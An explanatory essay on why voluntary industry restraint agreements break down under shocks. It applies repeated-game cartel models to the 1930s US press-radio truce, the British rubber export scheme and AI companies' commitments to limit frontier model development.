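# How crises break voluntary industry restraint, and how long AI commitments can last

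## Why a sudden event can break an agreement to hold back

A restraint agreement is an understanding, not enforced by law, in which firms or researchers hold back from something that could bring them money or credit. American broadcasters agreed to limit radio news in the 1930s, nuclear physicists agreed to hold back papers on fission in 1940, distillers kept to limits on television advertising for decades, and AI companies accepted limits on training and releasing their strongest models in the 2020s. A member is any party that has accepted the restraint, whether or not it signed anything. A defector is a member that breaks the restraint, and an outsider is a party that could do the restrained thing but never accepted the restraint. Some of these agreements held for years and then broke down soon after a shock, a sudden event that changes how much a party gains or loses by keeping or breaking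 the restraint.

Suppose four bakeries in a small town agree to stay shut on Sundays. People stock up on Saturday, so the town buys as much bread as before, each bakery still makes a quarter of the sales, and the bakers get a day off. The bakeries are the members. A bakery that opens one Sunday is a defector, and it will sell a lot that day. The supermarket on the ring road, which never joined, is an outsider. A festival that fills the town with visitors for one weekend is a shock.

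### The sum each member does

Economists worked out the logic of such agreements by studying price cartels, in which firms hold back from cutting prices. They model a cartel as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice again and again and can respond each time to what the others did before. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets out the standard version.

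Suppose that N equal members share a market worth 1 per period, so each earns 1/N. A member that defects takes the whole market for one period. The others then stop holding back too, and competition eliminates the profit, so the defector earns nothing afterwards. Members value a pound in the next period at d pounds today, so if d is 0.9, it is worth 90 pence. A pound in every future period, starting with the next, is then worth d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d) today, which is 9 pounds when d is 0.9.

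Now let a shock make the market worth s for one period, after which it goes back to 1. A member that keeps the agreement earns its share of the shock and its share of every later period:

s/N + (1/N) × d/(1 − d)

A defector earns s and nothing more. Keeping the agreement pays as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by N and moving the shock to one side gives the condition for restraint to survive:

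s ≤ d / ((1 − d)(N − 1))

Four members with d = 0.9 can therefore withstand a shock of 9/3, or three times normal trade. If d falls to 0.8, the future is worth only 4 instead of 9, so the same four members can withstand only 1.33 times normal trade. Ten members with d = 0.9 can withstand 9/9, or just normal trade. Their agreement is at its limit even without a shock, because each member gives up nine tenths of the market by holding back.

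If d reflected only the interest rate, a weekly d would be about 0.998 rather than 0.9, and four bakeries could resist a festival 166 times the size of their normal trade. Impatience alone would therefore break few agreements. But a period lasts as long as the others take to notice a breach and respond, which may be a week for a bakery and a year or more for a secret laboratory, so d can be much lower. If a defector keeps the whole market for T periods before anyone reacts, the condition in normal times becomes dᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/N. Four members with d = 0.9 can sustain the agreement if a breach stays hidden for two periods (0.81 against the required 0.75), but not three (0.73).

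The time available to respond can also shrink while an agreement runs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries whose computing power keeps growing during the pause. A country that secretly restarts would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years in. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, even without a shock. That date depends on assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, and halving the cost of monitoring moves it to nearly 32 months.

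### Three routes to breakdown

A sudden event can break an agreement most simply by raising the immediate reward for defecting. The festival raises s but leaves the future market unchanged, so a bakery gains more by opening on Sunday while the penalty stays the same. This depends on the boom being short. If the market tripled permanently, every term in the sum would triple, s would cancel, and the agreement would be exactly as safe as before, because the penalty for defecting would grow as much as the reward. Short emergencies, when everyone expects things to go back to normal, are therefore more dangerous to this kind of agreement than permanent growth.

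A shock can also lower the weight firms put on future profits. A firm that fears ruin has less reason to protect profits it may not be around to collect. Ivaldi and colleagues showed that the risk of an outsider's invention wiping out the existing firms works like a cut in d. A one-in-ten chance of disappearing each period multiplies a firm's d by 0.9. For four members who start at d = 0.9, a risk of ruin above one in six per period ends the agreement even when trade is normal.

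The prospect of a decisive win weakens an agreement in a similar way. Ivaldi and colleagues also model a case in which one member can make a breakthrough that drives its rival out for good. Two members then need a d of at least 1/(2(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a breakthrough in each period, so a p of 0.2 raises the requirement from 0.5 to 0.625. The value of the breakthrough doesn't affect this requirement, because a member is as likely to make it whether it cheats or not. In a race where cheating brings the breakthrough closer, the temptation to cheat would be stronger than their formula suggests.

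*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a July 2026 laboratory experiment in which 338 participants played a race in pairs, choosing repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move earned more immediately but built up a private risk of a setback. The most robust result was that players imitated their rivals. When the rival had just played unsafe, the odds of an unsafe reply were about 1.8 times as high in the fullest regression. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Being ahead lowered unsafe play when both players had just played safe, but this result was barely significant by the usual standard and faded when the researchers left out one control. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the preregistered hypotheses failed. The experiment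 supports imitation as a cause of breakdown rather better than it supports falling behind.

The remaining way a sudden event can break an agreement is through competition from outsiders. If the supermarket starts selling fresh bread on Sundays, the bakeries lose trade whether or not they keep their pact, and they cannot punish a shop that never joined it. If outsiders are going to take a share x of all future trade, a member's future gains from staying loyal shrink by that share, and so does the largest shock the agreement can survive. For four members with d = 0.9, an expected loss of half the trade cuts that shock from 3 to 1.5, and a loss of two thirds cuts it to 1. Ivaldi and colleagues found the same relation in a model where a rival enters with some probability in each period. As that probability approaches 1, so does the d that members need, and no real firm has a d of 1. An agreement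 can end this way without anyone cheating, since the bakers can look at their takings and decide together to drop the pact.

### Booms, slumps and suspicion

The condition above assumes that members can only hold back completely or not at all. Rotemberg and Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) lets cartels hold back partially and finds a milder result. Firms in the model see how strong demand is before they set prices. When demand is high, they gain more from undercutting rivals, but the punishment stays the same because it depends on average future demand. The cartel therefore lowers its own price just enough to make cheating unprofitable. For example, four members with d = 0.8 can sustain full restraint only in a market worth up to 1.33. In a boom worth 3, they lower the price until the market yields 1.33, giving up more than half of the possible profit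 to preserve the agreement. The "price war" is a planned price cut, with no cheating or punishment.

A partial retreat is possible only if the agreement allows something between full restraint and none. The two economists' earlier working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers a cartel that can charge only the full monopoly price or the fully competitive one. That cartel does collapse in booms. Many restraint agreements look more like this all-or-nothing cartel. Bakeries can all open for two hours on festival Sunday, but scientists who have agreed to keep a discovery quiet have no such halfway option.

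Rotemberg and Saloner offered four pieces of evidence. An American railroad cartel on the Chicago to New York route broke down worst in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the years of its largest grain shipments. American carmakers seem to have priced competitively in 1955, a boom year in which output jumped 45 percent, and collusively in the slower years on either side. The real price of cement tended to fall when the economy grew faster. In seven of the ten more concentrated manufacturing industries they compared, wages relative to the industry's own prices tended to rise with employment, which they read as a sign of price cutting in good times. The same was true of only three of the ten less concentrated industries. The railroad evidence is mixed. They conceded that the low prices may have caused the heavy shipments, so they looked instead at how long ice closed the competing lake route and at the size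 of the national harvest. The lakes stayed shut longest in 1881, but that year's harvest was the smallest of the seven they studied.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, described nearly the opposite pattern. Their cartel has to police itself without being sure what demand is. In a simplified version that Ivaldi and colleagues worked through, each firm sees only its own price and sales, and demand occasionally vanishes. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or a rival has undercut it. If firms always assumed that demand had vanished, everyone would cheat. So they must respond to zero sales with a price war long enough to deter cheating, then return to the high price. Breakdown in this model comes with weak demand, is temporary, and can happen even when no firm has cheated.

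Porter tested the idea on the same railroads and, by Rotemberg and Saloner's reading, found no sign that unexpectedly low demand had set off the price wars. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a broader study of American manufacturing, found little support for price wars in either booms or recessions, although prices in the industries with the highest margins did tend to move against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner would predict. But industry averages can easily miss a sudden collapse, and Green and Porter's mechanism still seems the right one where members cannot see what the others are doing, as is normal in research.

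Neither account considers whether demand is rising or falling. Rotemberg and Saloner assumed that today's demand doesn't help predict tomorrow's. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let demand rise and fall in a cycle that firms can foresee. The gain from cheating is still greatest in the boom, yet they found that firms have the hardest time colluding in recessions, because the profits that cheating would put at risk are shrinking. At the same level of demand, prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. A simple case from Ivaldi and colleagues illustrates the effect. Two firms in a steady market need a d of 0.5. If demand swings at random to 50% above or below normal, they need 0.60. If good and bad periods strictly alternate, they need about 0.63, because a firm tempted to cheat in a good period knows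 a bad one comes next. The bakeries' agreement is likewise most at risk at the last festival of the summer, when they know demand is about to fall.

### What the sum leaves out

A defector in the model loses only future profit. Real defectors may also feel guilty, lose staff or customers' goodwill, or lose a lawsuit. If F is the total of these costs, which fall on the defector alone, the largest shock the agreement can withstand is (d/(1 − d) + N × F)/(N − 1). Four members with d = 0.8 could withstand a shock of 1.33 without these costs, and 2.67 if F equals the whole market's profit in one normal period. Members can also make the punishment harsher than ordinary competition. Ivaldi and colleagues cite a European court case over shipping companies that chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted rival's ships. Competition law can weaken an agreement, because it usually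 bans explicit price agreements, so members of a price cartel cannot write down their terms or take a cheat to court.

The festival helps the defector without hurting the loyal members. An accident or a scare, by contrast, can make the restrained activity look dangerous to whoever does it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this possibility with two AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

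When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm gains by abandoning alone). When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium, but both firms racing at all times is not. In between, either can happen. In one numerical example, this middle range runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. A shock that raises the shared risk can therefore strengthen restraint, and someone who wants an agreement might reasonably hope for that kind of warning.

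In the middle band, both firms would be better off holding back, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races earns 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races from the start, and that small difference is enough to make it race. Hidden progress makes an agreement harder to sustain. If the rival learns of a breach only after a delay, the defector has a lasting lead by then, so in this band the agreement survives only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about disaster only for the profits they would lose. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would hold back more readily.

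This reasoning borrows the mathematics of price cartels. A price cartel raises its members' profits "at the detriment of consumers" (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007), so the public benefits when a member cheats. A pact to delay a dangerous product may instead protect the public, though Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of slowing AI suspect government intervention would mainly protect incumbents' profits. In both cases, a member deciding whether to defect weighs what it can gain now against what it would lose once the others stop holding back.

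## The press-radio truce in the United States, 1933 to 1938

In December 1933 the two national radio networks, CBS and NBC, agreed to stop competing with newspapers for news. CBS would close its reporting service and NBC would not start one. In return, the agencies that supplied the newspapers would give the networks material for two short bulletins a day. No law required the agreement, and nobody signed it. The bulletins began in March 1934. Fourteen months later two of the three agencies were selling news to any station that would pay, though the arrangement kept its name and office for another three and a half years.

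### How radio got ahead of the newspapers

Newspapers took most of their national news from three wire services, agencies that telegraphed the same stories to many papers. The largest, the Associated Press (AP), was a cooperative. Its roughly 1,200 member papers contributed their local news and could print one another's. The United Press (UP) and the International News Service (INS) sold news to clients. Jackaway (1995), in *Media at War*, traces much of what followed to this difference. If a big AP paper read AP news on its own radio station, listeners could hear the cooperative's stories before a small member without a station could print them. UP and INS had no shared pool to protect, and for years they gave stations news in exchange for a credit on the air, partly to win papers away from AP.

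In 1922 AP told its members not to broadcast its news. The rule began to fail at the 1924 presidential election, when the *Chicago Tribune* and 28 other papers, many of them AP members, got the returns for their stations from UP instead. In April 1925 AP began to allow broadcasts of news of "transcendent" national or international importance. At the 1928 election all three wire services gave radio the returns for free.

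Events in 1932 and 1933 then showed a much wider public how quickly radio could report news. Paul White, who ran the news at CBS for 13 years, listed in *News on the Air* the steps a newspaper took to report a breaking story. A reporter telephoned it in, a rewrite man typed it, editors checked it, and printers set it, proofed it, made a plate and ran the presses before drivers could take the paper to the newsstands. A fire might be under control by then, whereas a radio announcer could describe it while it burned.

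On 1 March 1932 kidnappers took the infant son of the aviator Charles Lindbergh. Stations around New York sent their publicity staff, many of them former newspapermen, to the family's house in New Jersey, and radio put out hundreds of bulletins in the first week. Newspaper executives complained that this was cutting into their sales. Jackaway describes the kidnapping as one of the first major stories that radio covered without help from the press, but Charnley (1948) writes in *News By Radio* that AP and the other news services helped radio spread the story and appeal for the child's return.

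The election that November did more damage, because the networks ended up using returns from all three wire services, none of which had planned to give them away. UP offered its returns to the networks for $1,000. CBS accepted, but UP then consulted its newspaper clients and raised the price to half the cost of its election coverage, somewhere between $35,000 and $60,000, and CBS declined. INS refused to sell or give anything. AP's directors had also decided not to supply radio, but its general manager, Kent Cooper, had heard about the $1,000 offer and didn't know it had been withdrawn. At the last minute he released AP's returns for free to keep UP from earning the fee. UP did not want AP to get all the credit, and the UP printers already in the network offices "mysteriously" came on. Many small papers protested to AP. It sent its members a questionnaire, which 1,103 of 1,197 answered, and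 more than 70 percent opposed giving the networks news even on events of transcendent importance.

In February 1933 a gunman shot at Franklin Roosevelt, the president-elect, in Miami. Roosevelt had told the reporters travelling with him that he would say nothing of interest that evening, so they were waiting at the railway station. But a local radio station was covering his appearance live. According to Broadcasting (1950), the radio industry's trade magazine, CBS's technical director, Ed Cohan, heard the shots on the radio while on holiday, rushed to the station and telephoned New York in time for the 10:30 news programme. At midnight he put an eyewitness on the national network. No newspaper could publish the story until hours later.

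All this happened when the newspaper industry was already in trouble. Jackaway puts newspaper advertising revenue at $800 million before the crash of October 1929 and $450 million in 1933, while radio's doubled from $40 million to $80 million between 1929 and 1932. It is less clear that radio was taking the newspapers' money. The publishers' own analysis, which Broadcasting reproduced, put newspapers' share of national advertising at about 45 percent in 1930 and slightly more in 1931 and 1932, while network radio's share rose from 5.3 to 11.3 percent. On those figures, the Depression had shrunk newspapers' income, and radio had grown at the expense of other media. Still, publishers who were laying off staff could see that radio was doing well.

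### From boycott to truce

AP's members voted on 24 April 1933 to give the networks no news. The resolution, reprinted in *NAB Reports*, the bulletin of the National Association of Broadcasters, also limited member papers with stations to brief bulletins on major events, which in practice meant 30 words and no sponsor. The ban changed little by itself, since according to *Broadcasting* the networks had received nothing from any wire service since the election. More than 100 newspaper-owned stations kept broadcasting news and now favoured UP and INS material. That same week the American Newspaper Publishers Association resolved that papers should print radio schedules only as paid advertising. Papers that dropped the schedules usually brought them back after readers protested.

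Publishers then pressured UP and INS, and both stopped selling to stations. Charnley notes that both services reserved the right to resume selling if competition made it necessary. This was an escape clause, a condition that lets a member drop its own restraint because a rival has not matched it.

The boycott pushed CBS to gather its own news. That autumn White built the Columbia News Service, with offices in New York, Washington, Chicago, Los Angeles and London and about 800 part-time correspondents, most of them newspaper reporters. The food company General Mills sponsored two bulletins a day. At NBC, one man, Abe Schechter, did most of the news gathering by telephone. He found that officials would take a call from NBC while newspaper reporters waited outside.

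Smaller stations often read the newspapers aloud. AP won an injunction against one of them, KSOO in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, that protected AP's news for at least 24 hours. A second suit, against KVOS in Bellingham, Washington, failed in December 1934 but succeeded on appeal a year later. The Supreme Court ended that case in 1936, ruling that AP had not shown enough damage for a federal court to hear it. Publishers never got a settled legal right that would have made a voluntary truce unnecessary.

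By December 1933 CBS wanted to settle with the newspaper publishers, though historians and contemporaries disagree about why. Many papers had stopped printing CBS's schedules, and publishers hinted that they would raise the matter of broadcasting licences in Washington. According to The Nation's *Radio Invades Journalism* (1935), they threatened a congressional inquiry, and stations had to renew their licences every six months. Radio Today's *The War Against Radio*, a trade article, says the broadcasters agreed with a gun pointed at their heads. Charnley thinks the threat over schedules had little effect. He gives more weight to a split between the networks, since NBC had hardly any news staff and CBS did not want to fight alone. CBS's president, William Paley, telegraphed the publishers to ask for a meeting, which took place at the Hotel Biltmore in New York on 11 and 12 December.

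### The terms, and who was outside them

The plan, soon known as the Biltmore Agreement, had ten points, which NAB Reports printed that month. CBS would dissolve its news service and NBC would stay out of news gathering. A new Press-Radio Bureau would receive the reports of all three wire services and select items of no more than 30 words for two daily broadcasts of up to five minutes each. Stations could air the first no earlier than 9:30 a.m. and the second no earlier than 9 p.m., long after the papers had gone on sale. They could not sell either broadcast to a sponsor. Radio commentators would keep to "generalization and background", which in the final version excluded anything less than 12 hours old. The broadcasters would pay for everything, and a committee of publishers could overrule the Bureau. According to an early account in the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1933), a Washington newsletter,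 the publishers promised in return to stop urging papers to drop radio schedules.

The one exception was that the Bureau could send out news of "transcendental importance" at any hour, written to make listeners want a newspaper. AP had adopted much the same exception after its first ban broke down during the 1924 election, and the negotiators probably knew that a rule without one would not last past the next big story.

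They left the plan unsigned on the advice of Elisha Hanson, the publishers' lawyer, who warned that somebody might attack it as an agreement in restraint of trade, which American competition law forbids (subscribers brought a similar charge against AI companies in 2026). The publishers had called their April measures "recommendations" for the same reason. With nothing signed, the working arrangement rested on good faith.

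Most of the country's stations had no part in the plan. Jackaway counts about 150 of 600 stations as network-owned or affiliated. Charnley's table lists 224 for NBC and CBS in 1934, which still leaves well over half outside the networks. Alfred McCosker, president of the broadcasters' association, attended only the first session, and his association took no position. The independent stations never accepted the terms, and neither did some newspapers that owned stations, including the *Chicago Tribune*. The plan's ninth point committed newspapers and networks to "cooperate" in limiting news on these other stations, but gave them no means to do so. H. V. Kaltenborn, a CBS commentator whose work the plan restricted, said its "only saving grace" was that it would not work.

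### How the truce came apart

The Press-Radio Bureau opened on 1 March 1934 with 125 subscribers to its New York service and 48 in Los Angeles. Its main competitor had started the night before, when Herbert Moore began sending news to 20 stations. Moore had been news editor of the CBS service that the Biltmore plan shut down. He thought the plan was a conspiracy to restrict news, and he also saw a business opportunity in it. He took many of his former colleagues with him, and three weeks after starting he turned the venture into a company, the Transradio Press Service. The truce had helped to create this outside competitor by putting a trained newsroom out of work and forbidding every member of the truce to sell the kind of news it had produced.

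Other broadcasters also started their own news services. The Yankee Network in New England hired a former statehouse reporter, who built a service covering the region for its eight stations and spent $90,000 in a year. KFI in Los Angeles set up a news exchange, and within days of the Bureau's opening the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1934) listed members as far away as Salt Lake City. The same newsletter reported that in April KFI and its neighbour KNX turned down the publishers' bulletins and kept their own service. Most of the new agencies lasted only weeks or months. By midsummer Transradio was the Bureau's chief, and perhaps only, competitor.

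Time's *Press* column (1934) described Transradio's Manhattan office as looking like any other wire service, except that its teletype machines fed radio stations. Clients got up to 50,000 words a day of stories that announcers could read unedited, enough for a 15-minute newscast at almost any hour. A small station in Casper, Wyoming, paid $15 a week and the Yankee Network paid $1,000. In October 1934 Transradio signed WOR, which reached the New York audience, for four 15-minute newscasts a day. It charged $1,500 a week, to rise to $5,000 if WOR found sponsors. The gap between those two prices gives some idea of what the Bureau's ban on sponsors was costing its members.

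Transradio also beat the Bureau on dramatic stories. Broadcasting (1950) credits it with a "clean beat", a lead over every rival, on the killing of the bank robber John Dillinger in July 1934. That autumn it was ahead on the assassination of King Alexander of Yugoslavia and on the extradition of Bruno Richard Hauptmann, the man accused of the Lindbergh kidnapping. Its client list grew steadily:

| Date | Press-Radio Bureau | Transradio | Source |
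|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, 1934 | 173 | 20 | Charnley |
| October 1934 | about 215 | 125 | Time |
| November 1934 | about 200 | about 150 | Broadcasting |
| Spring 1935 | 245 | 185 | Charnley |

Transradio supplied its own figures, and the wire services disputed much of what Moore said about its size. In June 1935 The Nation repeated a claim that Transradio and its short-wave affiliate served more stations than the Bureau, but Charnley's count does not support this. Even so, the Bureau started with almost nine times as many subscribers as Transradio, and a year later it had only about a third more.

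The committee that ran the Bureau responded by loosening the rules. It moved the evening bulletin from 9 o'clock to 6:30, allowed longer bulletins, and interpreted "transcendent" news broadly. In its first year the Bureau put out 4,670 special bulletins, nearly 13 a day, and 2,300 of them were about Hauptmann's trial. Others covered the 1934 elections and the World Series. Loosening the rules this way looks much like the planned price cut in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, but the publishers would not change their position on sponsorship.

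The Bureau also passed on other organizations' mistakes. In February 1935, AP wrongly reported that the Hauptmann jury had found him guilty with life imprisonment. The report went to 1,200 newspapers and, through the Bureau, to both networks, but the actual verdict sent Hauptmann to the electric chair. AP said its man in the locked courtroom had a short-wave transmitter hidden in a briefcase and was to send four buzzes for a life sentence. According to AP, a New York *Daily News* reporter with the same device sent four buzzes to tell his paper that the jury was coming in, and AP's operator upstairs picked up that signal by mistake. Time's *Press* column added that not everybody believed this explanation. Five days after the false report, AP garbled a Supreme Court ruling on gold bonds. Radio Today pointed out that Transradio had got both stories right.

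At their April 1935 convention the publishers voted to keep the Bureau for another year, but some were also dealing with Transradio, the company that the pact was supposed to keep out of business. According to The Nation, 27 publishers who owned stations had already bought Transradio's service for them and went on buying it after the vote. Charnley says only that 27 of the 114 stations with newspaper ties, about a quarter, were buying the service, trying it out or negotiating for it. WLW in Cincinnati, the largest station in the country, had dropped the Bureau for Transradio just before the convention.

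UP and INS left next. At the convention both said they opposed sponsored news "in principle", but had the publishers confirm their right to sell to radio if competition forced them to. The Nation says their salesmen were already looking for radio clients at the time. Within a month both services were offering news, with sponsors allowed, to any newspaper client that had a station, and soon afterwards to any station. In June CBS arranged for five stations it owned to take UP's full report for sponsored newscasts, but kept using the Bureau's unsponsored bulletins on its affiliates. The Bureau closed its Los Angeles office on 1 August.

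Early in 1936 E. H. Harris, the Indiana editor who led the publishers' radio committee, tried to organise a punishment for UP and INS. He urged newspapers to insist on a contract clause that would stop the two agencies from selling to radio the news that papers bought. Few papers wanted to, because more and more of them were in broadcasting themselves. Newspapers owned or had ties with 100 stations in 1934 and 211 in 1938. By January 1938 UP and Transradio each had 212 radio clients, and ten years later Transradio had only seven.

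The Press-Radio Bureau kept operating, eventually with AP as its only supplier, and CBS and NBC used its bulletins until December 1938. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1939) reported that nobody involved would give a reason for the networks' decision to drop them. WOR, which Transradio had been proud to sign, was still using the Bureau as a supplement. The publishers let the Bureau lapse by spring 1939.

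### What broke it

Jackaway gives several reasons for the collapse. The plan was unsigned, so nobody could enforce it. Independent stations outnumbered the members three to one and created a market for Transradio. Stations and wire services needed advertising money during the Depression. Newspapers with stations had also always had different interests from newspapers without them.

The missing signatures made it easy for UP and INS to leave, but they don't fully explain why the two left, because AP was just as free to go and held out against sponsored news for another four years. UP and INS had more to lose by staying, since they were businesses losing potential customers to a newcomer, while AP belonged to its papers, most of which had no station. A signed contract would not have bound Transradio or the independent stations either. The plan also ended up in court despite being unsigned.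 In May 1935 Transradio sued the networks, the wire services and some 1,400 newspapers for $1,170,000, alleging a conspiracy in restraint of trade. The publishers replied that the Bureau's bulletins were not commerce, because nobody could sponsor them, and that they could not have conspired against a company that did not exist when they met. Jackaway could not establish how the case ended, though it seems Moore never collected damages. Charnley says the parties settled out of court.

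The stations outside the pact are a much better explanation, because the order of events fits. They were outside it from the first day and became Transradio's clients, and the first wire services to leave were the ones that competed with Transradio most directly. In repeated-game terms, members had kept to the pact to protect their trade, but outsiders were taking a growing share of it, and members could respond only by loosening the pact or leaving. Moore thought money decided the outcome, remarking in 1935 that broadcasters did not want a free news service, however good, unless they could sell it to advertisers.

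The dramatic stories mattered a good deal before the truce, but their effect was to push the publishers together. Anger over the 1932 election returns led to AP's questionnaire and then to its ban, and the ban led to CBS's news service and the Biltmore meeting. Jackaway ranks the Depression first among the causes of the publishers' unity and treats the kidnapping and the Miami shooting as aggravating factors, which seems about right.

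There is little evidence that scoops drove Transradio's growth after March 1934. If they had, growth should have picked up after Dillinger's death in July. Moore reports that Transradio went from 20 clients to nearly 100 by some point in the summer, to 150 by December and to 185 by the next spring, so it grew fastest at the start. Three of its most important clients, the Yankee Network, KNX in Hollywood and WLS in Chicago, had signed up by late March, before it had any famous scoops. The counts are too coarse to rule out a jump in July, and beating the Bureau on an assassination was surely good advertising. But the pact restrained its members least on the biggest stories, because the exception for transcendent news let the Bureau cover them at any hour. The rules were more restrictive on ordinary days, when a member station had ten minutes of stale news that it could not sell and the independent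 across town had an hour of fresh news with a sponsor.

The sudden events that did break restraint outright were the elections of 1924 and 1932, although everyone knew they were coming. Both times, AP had meant to keep its returns off the air, but the gain from broadcasting them lasted only one night and a rival service was ready to supply whatever AP withheld. In 1932 Cooper had to decide quickly, using information that was already out of date. The Biltmore exception handled that kind of night fairly well, but the plan did nothing to counter the steady income that sponsors were offering on all other nights.

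The Munich crisis came too late to have helped break the truce. In September 1938, while Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia, CBS and NBC carried more than a thousand broadcasts from more than 200 reporters abroad, and Kaltenborn was on the air many times a day for about 20 days. The networks had built up their foreign staffs while the truce was nominally in force, although they had stopped gathering news at home. Charnley credits the crisis with making foreign reporting a regular part of radio, and stations across the country set up newsrooms afterwards. But by then UP and INS had been selling news to radio for more than three years, and the trade press had declared the feud over in the spring of 1936. Charnley's table shows 443 station subscriptions to the main news services in January 1937, 541 a year later and 611 in January 1939, so subscriptions grew less in the year of Munich than in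 the year before.

The Munich crisis may have hurried the last stages of the truce's collapse. The networks dropped the Bureau three months later, and in May 1939 AP let its members sell sponsorship of newscasts made from its reports. Charnley attributes AP's later decision to sell directly to stations to the income and to its members hearing rival services named on the radio all day. Broadcasting (1950) counted a dozen or more stations with sponsored AP news by the autumn of 1939, though AP charged extra for sponsored use, which kept its price slightly above those of UP, INS and Transradio.

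## Rubber, oil and car exports

Members of the press-radio truce lost business to companies that had never joined it, but the surviving client counts give only a rough idea of how much. Exports are easier to measure. Britain's rubber colonies limited theirs from 1922, the oil exporters from the 1970s and Japan's car makers from 1981. Governments backed all three limits, so a planter in Malaya or a car maker in Japan could not simply ignore a quota. But no court could enforce the limits between countries. A government could drop its own limit when it liked and had no way to impose one on another country.

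### Rubber without the Dutch

Planters in Malaya and Ceylon, then British colonies, expanded during the First World War, and the postwar slump left them with far more rubber than they could sell. In 1922 a pound of rubber sold for around 9 pence in London and cost an estate about 10 pence to produce. According to the historian Silvano Wueschner, British producers persuaded the colonial authorities to regulate exports. A committee under Sir James Stevenson drew up the plan, which took effect that November.

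Local committees assessed how much each estate could produce, and the estate could export a set percentage of that "standard production" at a low duty. If it shipped more, it paid a duty that rose to prohibitive rates on all its exports, not just the excess, according to the trade study *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods*. The Hokitika Guardian (1922), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the percentage would start at 60 and change by five points a quarter until rubber averaged 1s. 3d. a pound.

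Suppose a British estate can produce 100 pounds of rubber for 10d. a pound. At a price of 9d. it loses 100d. by selling the lot. If the limit lifts the price to 15d. but allows the estate to sell only 60 pounds, it makes a profit of 300d. A Dutch estate with the same costs and no limit sells 100 pounds and makes 500d. The scheme could rescue the British planters, but growers who stayed out would gain more.

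The Dutch stayed out of the scheme. The government of the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), the other major source of rubber, doubted that it could control thousands of small native growers. But British-owned estates there, which produced 25 to 30 percent of the colony's rubber, agreed to follow the scheme voluntarily if Malaya and Ceylon made it compulsory. So did growers in Sarawak, Borneo and southern India.

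For more than two years the results disappointed the planters. The price averaged less than 1s. 3d. in seven of the first 11 quarters, as the colonial secretary, Leo Amery, confirmed in Parliament (Hansard, 1925). The percentage fell to 50 by the end of 1924. Then American tyre makers began switching to low-pressure tyres, which gave a softer ride and used about two pounds more rubber each. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* puts the price at 1s. 6d. in January 1925 and more than 4s. by June. The government raised the percentage every quarter, but from such a low level that full exports resumed only in February 1926.

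Many planters missed the boom. In July 1925 a member of parliament said that middlemen were selling rubber for 4s. after buying it from growers for between 1s. 4d. and 1s. 10d., and the minister agreed, according to Hansard. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on cartels, reports that rubber had the highest markup in one sample of 54 cartels, at 400 percent over cost. At a cost of 10d., that markup gives a price of 4s. 2d., so the figure seems to describe the 1925 peak rather than an ordinary year.

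Meanwhile the Dutch East Indies kept selling. In the same July debate another member said that rubber from the Dutch plantations had risen from 15 to 37 percent, presumably of world supply, and the minister said he was aware of it. The trade's own figures put the starting share closer to a quarter, but the share clearly rose. A week later, according to Hansard, Amery told the Commons that nobody had accurate statistics for the Dutch colony, but he understood that its producing area and output had both grown, "especially from native sources". British exports were lower in 1924 than in 1922.

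Those native growers were mostly farmers in Sumatra and Borneo who had planted rubber among their food crops. They needed little cash to keep going, and they tapped more trees when the price rose. A new tree takes about six years to yield, so most of the early increase in output came from trees already in the ground. Rubber from trees planted in response to the 1925 price reached the market in the early 1930s. By 1927 Malaya and Ceylon supplied about half of the world's rubber exports, down from about two thirds in 1922, and the Dutch East Indies supplied nearly two fifths.

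The price spike also turned the United States, the biggest customer, against the restrictions. Herbert Hoover, the American commerce secretary, campaigned for their repeal and encouraged American companies to develop their own sources of rubber. Firestone leased land in Liberia in 1926, and Ford began clearing forest in Brazil soon afterwards. Tyre makers also used more reclaimed rubber.

In April 1926 the British government announced that restriction would resume if rubber averaged less than 1s. 9d. over the quarter, although 1s. 3d. had originally seemed a fair return, according to a question in Hansard (1926). The price fell short, and from May 1927 exports were again limited to 60 percent. In April 1928 the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, announced that the scheme would end on 1 November. Rubber lost about half its value between January and April 1928.

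The limit lasted another three years after the boom of 1925, and no member broke it to take advantage of the high prices. But the boom weakened the scheme indirectly by making it profitable for outsiders to expand. By the time the British government gave up, it was restricting its own colonies largely for the benefit of Dutch ones.

The Dutch agreed to restrict output in 1934, after rubber had fallen below 3d. in the Depression and growers in both empires were desperate. Britain, India, the Netherlands, France and Siam (now Thailand) signed an agreement that covered more than nine tenths of the world's output, set a quota for each territory and restricted new planting. The price recovered to about 9d. in 1937. Uneven enforcement, strictest in Malaya, caused problems, but no large producer was left outside to take the trade that members gave up. The agreement ended early in 1942, when the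 Japanese army overran Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. The two schemes lasted for similar periods, six years and not quite eight, but ended for different reasons, and it is hard to say how the second would have fared without the war.

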